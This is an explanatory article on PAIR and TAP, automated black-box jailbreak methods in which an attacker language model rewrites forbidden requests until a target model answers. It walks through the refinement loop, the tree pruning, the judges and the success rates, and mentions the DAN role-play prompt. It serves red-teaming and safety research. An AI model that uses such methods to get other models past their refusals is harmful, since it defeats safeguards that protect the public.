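# PAIR and TAP: automated black-box jailbreaks using an attacker language model

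## What a black-box jailbreak is and how success is counted

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) are two methods for finding jailbreaks automatically. In both, one language model rewrites a forbidden request until another language model answers it. Developers can use such methods for red teaming, which means attacking their own model to find its weaknesses. Other people can also use them, without any special knowledge of language models.

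Patrick Chao, Alexander Robey, Edgar Dobriban, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and Eric Wong, all at the University of Pennsylvania, described PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), first submitted on October 12 of that year. They presented an early version at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year and revised the paper in July 2024. It appeared in 2025 at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, according to *Publications*, a list on Robey's website. TAP, which extends PAIR's framework, followed in December 2023. Anay Mehrotra, Manolis Zampetakis, Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson, Hyrum Anderson, Yaron Singer and Amin Karbasi, who worked at Yale University, Google Research and the company Robust Intelligence, described it in *Tree of Attacks* (2023) and published the work in the main track of NeurIPS 2024.

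### Refusal training and its gaps

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, some of it objectionable. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain kinds of request, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and the training makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. Mehrotra and colleagues recount that experts from various fields wrote prompts by hand to expose GPT-4's failures. Many developers also give the model standing instructions (a system prompt) and add filters that block bad inputs or outputs.

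Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the remaining gaps to two causes. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that the model is less likely to refuse than to comply. The second is mismatched generalization. The original training text covers far more than the safety training, so a model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without ever having been trained to refuse one. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts jailbreaks by these two causes.

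Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. Their mild example is a question about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Mehrotra and colleagues use a similar question and count the attack as a success if the model gives relevant instructions, and as a failure if it declines or explains how to make a stop sign instead. Success does not depend on the quality of the answer. Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for accuracy, though they mention that jailbroken replies often looked informative. A jailbreak in this sense therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that its answer would be of real use to a criminal.

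### Two ways to sort attacks

Prompt-level attacks, one kind of jailbreak, rely on the meaning of the prompt. They reword the request or place it inside a story or argument, using language a person could have written. For example, the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt, which spread on social media after ChatGPT's release, gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character called DAN.

A token-level attack works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's input, and selects them for their effect on the output whether or not they form sentences. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in the main experiments. The attacker chooses an opening line in which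 the model agrees to the request, and the algorithm looks for the suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimizes

L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to estimate how swapping in a different token at each position of the suffix would change L. It then tries a batch of promising replacements and keeps the one with the lowest L. L does not reward readable text, so the suffixes are often gibberish.

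GCG needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because it cannot compute its gradients without them. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial chatbot, can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the weights or internal computations. Wei and colleagues also assume that a black-box attacker cannot change the system prompt or tamper with the message history.

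NIST (2025), the US national standards institute, uses the attacker's knowledge as one axis of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some attacks fall between black-box and white-box. Slides by Vassilev on the same subject also list "gray-box" attacks, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack that needs the probabilities a model assigns to tokens but not its weights.

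PAIR and TAP are prompt-level, black-box methods, like nearly every jailbreak that people wrote by hand, but they added automation.

### What was missing before October 2023

Handwritten jailbreaks were effective but laborious. The attacks that Wei and colleagues designed around their two causes succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Someone had to think of each approach, try it and revise it, and developers who wanted to find vulnerabilities before attackers did had to hire people to do the same. For example, the dataset that Anthropic released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) holds 38,961 red-team attacks.

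GCG removed the need for a human to write the jailbreak, but it required the weights of at least one model and hundreds of thousands of trial prompts per request. An attacker could find a suffix on open models and then send it to a closed one, but this had mixed results, and the odd text of the suffixes made them easy for a filter to catch.

In a small exercise in the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues returned to the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5. One author reworded the readable part of each prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. The suffixes were still in place, so this was not a clean test of rewording alone, but it suggests that a little rephrasing helped a lot, and a language model can do that rephrasing.

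Earlier work had also used one language model to test another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, passed them to a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. The first model wrote half a million questions without any examples to imitate, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew offensive replies. Training it by reinforcement learning to provoke such replies raised the rate above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible".

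That work looked for any question that would draw a harmful reply from the chatbot. A jailbreaker wants an answer to a particular request, which is a narrower and in some ways harder task. Chao and colleagues also objected that the earlier method relied on prompt engineering, meaning that people had to write instructions for the question-writing model. The objection also applies to PAIR, up to a point, because they wrote careful instructions for their attacker too, though they could reuse the same templates for every request.

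### Attacker, target and judge

Both methods give out three roles. The attacker model writes and rewrites candidate prompts. The target model is the one under attack, and each prompt sent to it counts as one query. The judge decides whether a reply is a jailbreak; it can be a language model or a simple rule. (In the TAP paper the judging model goes by the name of evaluator, and it has a second job, which is to throw out candidate prompts that have drifted off topic.) Chao and colleagues state the problem like this:

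find P such that Judge(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P)

Here P is the prompt, R is the target's reply, and q_T(P) is the range of replies the target T might give to P, each with its probability. The tilde means that R is drawn at random from that range, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To reduce this variation, the experiments in both papers set the target's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever possible. They also limited the target's replies to 150 tokens, about a paragraph, so the judge has to assess a long answer from its beginning.

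The judge has to take account of the original request, even though it does not appear in the formula. Suppose the attacker model turns the stop-sign question into one about repairing a fallen stop sign. The target will answer at length, but this is not a jailbreak because the answer does not fulfill the original request. PAIR handles this by fixing an objective in advance and using it to guide both the writing and the scoring of prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues replace P with the original request in their version of the judge.

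Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, so researchers have to choose what the judge accepts. The crudest judge is a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a rule from the GCG paper, under which an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of about thirty strings, most of them typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule counts a rambling reply that never addresses the request as a success. It also counts a full set of instructions as a refusal if they mention in passing that the act is "illegal", because that word is on the list.

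A language model can judge a reply by its meaning. Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success, whereas the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper uses Llama Guard, an open model built to classify content as safe or unsafe. These judges also make mistakes, so a success rate depends partly on the judge.

### The attack success rate

Take n harmful requests and allow the attack at most K attempts at each. For request number i, let sᵢ be 1 if the judge accepts at least one of those attempts as a jailbreak, and 0 if it accepts none. Then

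attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose an attack gets up to three attempts at each of five requests and stops working on a request once it succeeds. It succeeds on the first request at the first attempt, the third request at the third attempt, and the fourth request at the second attempt. It never succeeds on the second or fifth. The success rate is 60%, because the attack succeeded on three of the five requests. It sent 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 12 prompts, and three of them worked, so a randomly chosen prompt had a 25% chance of being a jailbreak. With a single attempt per request, the same attack on the same model would have had a 20% success rate.

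This way of counting suits the question of security, because an attacker needs only one success. But a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing K. PAIR's standard setting allows up to 90 queries per request. Even a few attempts can raise the rate considerably. When Zou and colleagues sent GCG suffixes to GPT-4, the best single suffix worked on 34.5% of 388 requests, but when they tried several suffixes in turn and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 46.9%. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to err. If it wrongly accepts one harmless reply out of 90, the search ends and the request counts as a success.

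### The requests themselves

Most of the published figures for PAIR and TAP are based on two sets of requests. The older set comes from AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues compiled for GCG, on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination and threats. The PAIR team chose 50 of these requests, in 32 categories, and Mehrotra and colleagues used the same 50 for their main comparison. They also used an uncensored model to write 123 variants of the 50, but only after finishing their experiments on the first set. This was a sensible precaution against tuning the method to the requests used to test it, although the new requests are similar to the old ones.

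The newer set comes from JailbreakBench, whose authors include all six PAIR authors. It has 100 misuse behaviors, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as physical harm and disinformation. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from other published collections. They made sure that each behavior was distinct and that a model could carry it out in text. They note that many earlier datasets contained duplicates or requests that nobody could fulfill. Each harmful behavior is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless behaviors help detect models and defenses that refuse harmless requests too.

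The main results in the revised PAIR paper come from these 100 behaviors, and TAP's come from the 50 AdvBench requests, so the two papers' headline figures do not measure the same thing. Both sets are also small. In the AdvBench subset, one request changes the success rate by two percentage points.

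## How PAIR and TAP search for a prompt

In both PAIR and TAP, the attacker model refines its prompt using the target's reply and the judge's score. PAIR runs many short conversations of this kind in parallel. TAP builds a tree of prompts and prunes the branches that look unpromising.

### PAIR's loop

Chao and colleagues divide each round of PAIR into four steps:

1. The attacker model generates a candidate prompt.
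2. The target model receives the prompt and replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else.
4. If the score is 0, the prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

The search stops at the first score of 1, or after K rounds. If A is the attacker model and C is its conversation so far, one round looks like this:

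P ~ q_A(C), R ~ q_T(P), S = Judge(P, R), C ← C + [P, R, S]

The attacker writes each prompt using C, which contains everything it has tried in that conversation. The target gets only P, as the first message of a new conversation, so its earlier refusals cannot influence its reply. Any jailbreak PAIR finds is therefore a single message, which someone could send to another model.

Before each new prompt, the attacker writes a short assessment of how to improve on the last one, because language models tend to do better when they write out their reasoning first. The attacker's standing instructions contain the objective, the required format and some examples. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of these instructions, based on role-playing, logical appeal and appeals to authority, and normally used different versions in different conversations. Role-playing worked best, producing 82 of the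 88 jailbreaks against Vicuna, a small open chat model.

Each of these conversations is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each at most K rounds deep, so it sends at most N × K queries. (K is the depth of one stream here, as in the PAIR paper, whereas in the previous section it was the total number of attempts at a request.) The standard setting is N = 30 and K = 3, which gives the limit of 90 queries. A third of these are opening prompts, which the attacker writes before receiving any reply.

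With Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, as the attacker and Vicuna as the target, PAIR took 34 seconds and about $0.03 on average to find a jailbreak. It needed no local graphics processor because it can query all its models over the internet. GCG took 1.8 hours and used 72 GB of graphics memory.

Each PAIR query also requires a call to the attacker and a call to the judge, so a full search of 90 queries takes 270 model calls. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success rate that penalizes extra steps. PAIR's score fell more than GCG's under this measure, probably because each PAIR iteration uses more resources, according to the paper.

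### TAP's tree

TAP has three settings: the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d. The original request forms the root of the tree. Mehrotra and colleagues then repeat the following loop up to d times:

1. **Branch.** For each prompt at the tips of the tree, the attacker model writes b new versions.
2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** The judge compares each version with the original request and discards those that no longer ask for the same thing. The target has not received anything yet.
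3. **Query and score.** The remaining prompts go to the target, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. **Prune low scores.** If more than w prompts remain, TAP keeps the w with the highest scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

Each branch keeps its own conversation history, so different branches can pursue different strategies. If b = 1 and TAP skips both pruning steps, the tree is a single chain of prompts, equivalent to one stream of PAIR.

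Mehrotra and colleagues added branching and pruning because of two weaknesses they had noticed in PAIR. Its streams all start from the same conversation history, and many of their opening prompts used nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's prompts also drifted off topic, and when an off-topic prompt stayed in the history, the next one was more likely to be off topic as well.

The main experiments used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. Suppose that no prompt is off topic and none succeeds. The first round sends 4 prompts, and all of them survive because the tree has room for 10. The second round sends 4 × 4 = 16, of which 10 survive. Every later round sends 10 × 4 = 40. Over ten rounds this comes to

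4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries

Mehrotra and colleagues give a simpler upper bound of w × b × d = 400 queries, which counts the first two rounds as full size. In practice, TAP averaged fewer than 30 queries on most targets because it stops at the first success and never sends the off-topic prompts.

TAP makes one model call to write each prompt and another to check its topic, even if it then discards the prompt without sending it to the target. A low query count is useful to an attacker who wants to avoid notice or has to pay for access to the target, but it does not measure total computing. With GPT-4 as judge, TAP cost less than $3 per request on the commercial models. PAIR cost far less, at three cents, but that figure comes from an easier target and a small open judge.

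### What branching and pruning contribute

To measure the effects of branching and off-topic pruning separately, Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP on GPT-4 Turbo without branching, and then with branching but without off-topic pruning. Their result for PAIR on the same 50 requests covers the case with neither.

| Method | Branching | Off-topic pruning | Success rate | Mean queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
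| TAP | yes | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without off-topic pruning | yes | no | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | no | yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | no | no | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching accounted for most of the difference in success rate, and off-topic pruning saved queries. When combined with branching, pruning also seems to have raised the success rate from 72% to 84%, though that is a difference of only six requests. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the increase to the limit on width, because off-topic prompts left in the tree can take up the ten places and push out prompts that might have worked.

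The result without branching is harder to interpret. A single chain sends few queries, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run succeeded. All 40 runs failed on 26 of the 50 requests, for a total of 1,040 failed runs. The whole experiment used about 1,655 queries, so the failed runs sent at most 1.6 queries each on average, although each could have sent ten. Most of them must have ended almost immediately, presumably because the off-topic check removed their only prompt. Branching therefore also helps because a tree can lose one prompt and continue with others. Since most of the failed chains were so short, the experiment is weak evidence of how well a long single chain would have worked.

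PAIR's row shows an average of exactly 60 queries against Llama 2, where it never succeeded, so its limit in these experiments was evidently 60. TAP could use several times as many on a difficult request.

When the attacker's instructions were much simpler and omitted the detailed examples, TAP still succeeded on 82% of requests, but it needed 35 queries on average. With GPT-3.5 as judge, TAP's success rate fell to 4%, because GPT-3.5 repeatedly classified failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search after four or five queries.

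Replacing the ten-point scale with a yes-or-no score had almost no effect, and TAP still reached 86% with 23.4 queries. This is surprising because a "yes" ends the search, so every prompt that reaches the second pruning has the same score and TAP must choose arbitrarily which ones to keep. At least on GPT-4 Turbo, the second pruning seems to have helped mainly by keeping the tree small rather than by picking out the best prompts.

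### Does feedback make the search efficient?

When Chao and colleagues let PAIR's streams run for up to 12 rounds, jailbreaks were most likely to come at the first or second query, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. With more than 50 rounds, the results got worse because the attacker became stuck in a loop, so they chose many short streams. These results give some reason to doubt their claim that PAIR "critically relies" on the exchange between attacker and target.

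Later work found the same pattern. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), a group that included two of PAIR's authors and three of TAP's, ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama 2 in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*. Only two of the jailbreaks, 11% of the total, came after the third round. They noticed that after a few refusals, PAIR tended to move away from the original request to avoid more. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that successes on Anthropic's 2026 Claude models also usually came within one or two refinement steps.

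The easy requests succeed first and drop out, which leaves the hard ones for later rounds. The number of new jailbreaks would fall from round to round even if each prompt were a little better than the one before, so this decline does not prove that feedback is useless.

But there is a simpler explanation for much of PAIR's success, which is that it makes many attempts. If each attempt has the same probability p of working, independently of the others, then

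probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × K)

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of p = 0.01. One attempt works 1% of the time, but 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, without any learning. They warn that the formula need not hold for attacks that adapt or for requests of unequal difficulty. If, for instance, half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half cannot succeed, the average is still 0.01, but the success rate after 90 attempts is only 42%.

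Nguyen and colleagues also tried repetition without any attacker model. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, at a temperature of 0.8 so that the replies varied. A strict judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, whereas none had succeeded in their ordinary test without a jailbreak. A much cruder test, which only checks replies for refusal phrases, gave 100%. Sending the same prompt again would achieve little with the target's temperature at zero, as in most of the PAIR and TAP experiments. In those experiments, the variety came from the attacker, which PAIR runs at a temperature of 1.

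A direct test of feedback would give the attacker model the same number of attempts but hide the target's replies from it. No ablation in the main text of either paper does this. The closest ablation in the PAIR paper drops the written assessment of how to improve, which lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%. That drop may be mostly chance, since the same default setup scored 88% elsewhere in the paper. Dropping the examples from the instructions lowered the rate more, to 76%.

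*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports another partial test, which ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and a series of different judges. Better judges were better at picking the most promising prompt. But when a separate classifier checked all the replies afterwards, the share of requests with at least one success hardly changed with the judge. The judge's scores apparently did not help the attacker write better prompts. This agrees with TAP's results for yes-or-no scores, but in both cases the attacker could still read the target's replies.

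Some evidence suggests that feedback does help. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first sent their attacker's prompts to the targets unchanged. These prompts failed, so they added PAIR's refinement. This also gave them more attempts and another set of attacker instructions, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Franco's results vary by target. A single persuasive rewrite, with no feedback, did almost as well as TAP against Claude Fable 5.1 (7.6% compared with 8.8%) but much worse against Fable 5 (0.4% compared with 5.0%), though TAP also had more attempts.

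The clearest evidence that feedback helps comes from a different kind of attack. Sabbaghi and colleagues built a method that, like GCG, measures how probable each prompt makes an agreeing reply. The attacker's side then receives a ranking of the prompts by this measure. The method found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round, and its success rate fell when the ranking was reversed. But it needs a model's token probabilities, which PAIR and TAP do not use. A flat refusal contains much less information, because refusals look much alike. PAIR's efficiency probably comes more from a varied supply of good opening prompts than from what the attacker learns from the replies, though nobody can be sure without the missing test.

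### The choice of attacker model

PAIR's success rate depends partly on which model writes the prompts. Chao and colleagues compared three attackers against Vicuna. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because it had more safety training and was harder to hold to the required format.

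The choice of attacker model can matter much more on a tougher target. Sabbaghi and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B and found that replacing Vicuna with Mixtral as the attacker raised PAIR's success rate from 20% to 66% and a TAP variant's from 18% to 76%. Changing the attacker made far more difference than switching between PAIR and the TAP variant.

A good attacker model must be both capable and willing, and safety training makes models less willing. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack that plans over many turns, found that most of the instruction-tuned models it tried refused the role, and it ended up using only models from the Qwen 3 family. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused openly, which broke the program. At other times it filled in all the required fields but never wrote a real attack, so the two models had long, pointless exchanges. The second failure is worse for a safety test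 because the target looks robust even though it was never attacked.

Researchers have found various ways to keep the attacker model from refusing. Feffer and colleagues turned off reasoning in their attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, because it refused when allowed to reason first. Franco used open models whose safety training had already been removed. Panfilov and colleagues removed it themselves from 22 open models so that refusals would not affect their comparison of the models' abilities.

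Their study is the largest on this question, with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They used PAIR, TAP and two other attacks, allowed up to 25 attempts per request, and measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between exam score and average success. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because writing a jailbreak resembles persuasion.

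What counted most was the gap between the two models. If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions, Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The median of their fitted curves is then

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

For two models with equal scores, this gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 50% would succeed about 7% of the time against a target that scores 73%. If the scores were swapped, it would succeed about 72% of the time. These rates use the best of the four attacks for each pair of models.

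By this estimate, any fixed attacker becomes less effective as targets improve. Vicuna, the attacker in TAP's main experiments, would be a poor choice for testing a model from 2026, and a low success rate with such an attacker would be weak evidence of what a stronger one could do. Feffer and colleagues found that success rates on the same open targets rose when they used a frontier model as the attacker.

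The gap does not explain every result. All three sizes of Llama 2, as well as Llama 3 8B, resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median curve. They suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

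## Success rates, query counts and transfer to other models

Published success rates for PAIR and TAP range from 0% to 100%, depending on the target, the judge and the setup. The oldest figures are mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the models tested.

### The original results

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on the 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. They took GCG's figures from the PAIR paper. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per request.

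| Target | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98%, 11.8 | 94%, 14.7 | 98%, 256,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4%, 66.4 | 0%, 60.0 | 54%, 256,000 |
| GPT-4 | 90%, 28.8 | 60%, 39.6 | needs weights |
| GPT-4o | 94%, 16.2 | 78%, 40.3 | needs weights |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60%, 116.2 | 24%, 55.0 | needs weights |

GCG's 256,000 queries come from 500 steps of 512 trial prompts each. The attacker runs them on a private copy of the model, so they do not cost the same as queries to a commercial model. Of the three methods, only GCG worked well on Llama 2.

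On Claude 3 Opus, TAP sent twice as many queries per request as PAIR but succeeded more often. Dividing queries by successes gives about 194 queries per jailbreak for TAP and 229 for PAIR.

The PAIR paper counts queries differently, averaging only over the requests on which PAIR succeeded. On GPT-4, Chao and colleagues report a success rate of 48% and 23.7 queries per success. If every failed search used its full 90 queries, the average over all requests was

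0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90 ≈ 58 queries

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title therefore leave out the cost of failures.

The 48% also differs from the 60% in the table, but the two tests differed in almost every way. Chao and colleagues attacked a later version of GPT-4, which they elsewhere call GPT-4 Turbo. They used the 100 JailbreakBench behaviors, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. In an appendix to their paper, which uses the 50 AdvBench requests and Vicuna as the attacker, PAIR's rate on GPT-4 is 62%, so the two groups roughly agree when their setups are similar. Changes in setup can have much larger effects. For example, GCG's rate on Llama 2 is 54% in the same appendix and 2% in the main results.

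### From a success rate to harmful help

A 90% success rate on GPT-4 does not by itself mean that GPT-4 will help with 90% of harmful requests. That would follow only if the judge were right, the answers were useful, real attackers had the same budget as the test, and the public used the same system that the researchers tested.

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with human judgment. They collected 100 prompts with their replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and used the majority vote of three expert annotators as the correct label for each.

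| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies accepted | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Refusal-phrase rule from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Classifier based on BERT, a small language model | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from a 2023 NeurIPS competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

The PAIR paper uses Llama Guard to judge jailbreaks because the priority was to avoid counting harmless replies as successes, and because anyone can run it. Llama Guard missed almost half of the jailbreaks.

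These error rates do not apply directly to a search. If Llama Guard misclassified 7% of all harmless replies as jailbreaks at random, then 90 harmless replies would produce at least one false success 99.9% of the time, and PAIR would have scored close to 100% on every model. But it scored 0% on Claude 2 after sending about 9,000 prompts, so Llama Guard evidently almost never misclassifies plain refusals. Its mistakes probably come from in-between replies, such as a partial answer or a general lecture on the topic, so its error rate will depend on how often the target writes those.

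For TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, acting as the judge, wrongly marked 13% of harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed no real ones. They also graded the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. With GPT-4 as the target, TAP's success rate fell from 90% to 74% while PAIR's stayed at 60%, which cut TAP's lead from 30 points to 14. On GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR's rate rose from 44% to 58%. That increase is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the judge missed no jailbreaks, though the human graders may have applied a looser standard. TAP still had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target.

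Nguyen and colleagues showed in October 2026 that the evaluation procedure can greatly change a measured success rate. They ran a small version of PAIR against Llama 2, with at most nine replies per request. PAIR's success rate was 88% when they counted any reply without a refusal phrase, 60% with a trained classifier, and 8% when the model Qwen3-30B scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The procedures also differ in how they choose among the final replies of PAIR's three streams, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 scores against human labels in this setting, so the true rate may not be 8%. But the refusal-phrase rule clearly fails on some attacks. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96% by this rule and 2.7% with Qwen3. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, they found that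 31 only translated the request back into English.

Even when a jailbreak is correctly judged successful, the answer may not be useful. In one of the successes that Mehrotra and colleagues print, the objective was a recipe for a homemade explosive. GPT-4 Turbo's reply lists the traditional ingredients of gunpowder and explains what each one does, which is information found in an encyclopedia.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Dangerous answers are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. They tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found a consistent drop in accuracy. In mathematics, all the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A model trained to refuse arithmetic may not behave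 like one trained to refuse weapons questions. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unrestricted one.

The query budget can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues compared rewriting, which rephrases a request repeatedly, with DeepInception, which places it inside nested fictional scenes. On Vicuna, rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches and DeepInception had one reply. With one search for rewriting and five replies for DeepInception, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. A real attacker could also make more than 90 queries.

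Researchers usually test a model through an API, but a commercial product may add its own instructions, filters and monitoring. A success rate measured without these layers is weak evidence of how often an attack would get through them.

### Three Claude models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, uses a more careful judging process. It covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. During an attack, a fast scorer flagged apparent successes. A panel of five models from different companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

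| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The requests, attacker, query budget and judge all changed between the 90% result on GPT-4 and the result of under 9% here, so the drop doesn't measure progress in the target models alone. TAP's tree was much smaller, with a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. Under the original algorithm, this allows at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries per request, compared with 340 in the TAP paper. A larger tree might not have found many more jailbreaks, though, since slightly more than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

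PAIR had a larger budget of 8 streams and 12 rounds, or 96 queries, but its runs were incomplete. They covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped the run. Franco gave up on PAIR for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. In the four categories that PAIR completed against Fable 5, it found 158 jailbreaks and TAP found 121. The overall averages don't show this difference because PAIR's average covers different requests from TAP's.

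The panel rejected 46% of TAP's flagged successes on Opus 4.8, 40% on Fable 5 and 6% on Fable 5.1, where a different model did the flagging. It rejected 70% of PAIR's on Fable 5 and 84.5% on Opus 4.8. PAIR's 333 confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 imply that its scorer flagged about 2,150 of 4,346 requests. A study that relied on the scorer alone would have reported success rates of 49% for PAIR and 16% for TAP on this model, instead of about 8% and 9%. PAIR probably had a higher rejection rate because of its larger budget, and it may also have missed some real jailbreaks that it would have found if the search had continued.

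The panel members also disagreed with one another. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flagged answers, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5 however many votes Franco required, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on the threshold. TAP combined with the persuasive rewrite succeeded slightly more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1 if one vote was enough (10.4% compared with 9.9%), but much less often if all five had to agree (1.4% compared with 4.1%).

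Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it gave no answer. It returned text for only 56% of the prompts in those two attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts that got an answer, TAP's success rates were much closer together, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5 is not much harder to break when it does answer. That may be so, but giving no answer also offers protection, and the original rates are the ones that measure how often an attacker gets a harmful answer.

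Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so Fable 5.1's higher rate may partly reflect a stronger attacker. Franco regards the direction of the difference as more reliable than its size. The tests did not include the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a production system, which would lower the rates. But the panel reviewed only what the scorer had flagged, so it could not recover jailbreaks that the scorer missed. No one has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. Franco's lab also develops HackAgent, the toolkit that ran the attacks, so it has some interest in showing that the toolkit finds weaknesses.

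The averages also hide large differences between topics. The two attacks together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 on requests about psychological manipulation. For an attacker with one particular request in mind, the success rate on that topic matters more than the average.

### Two later checks

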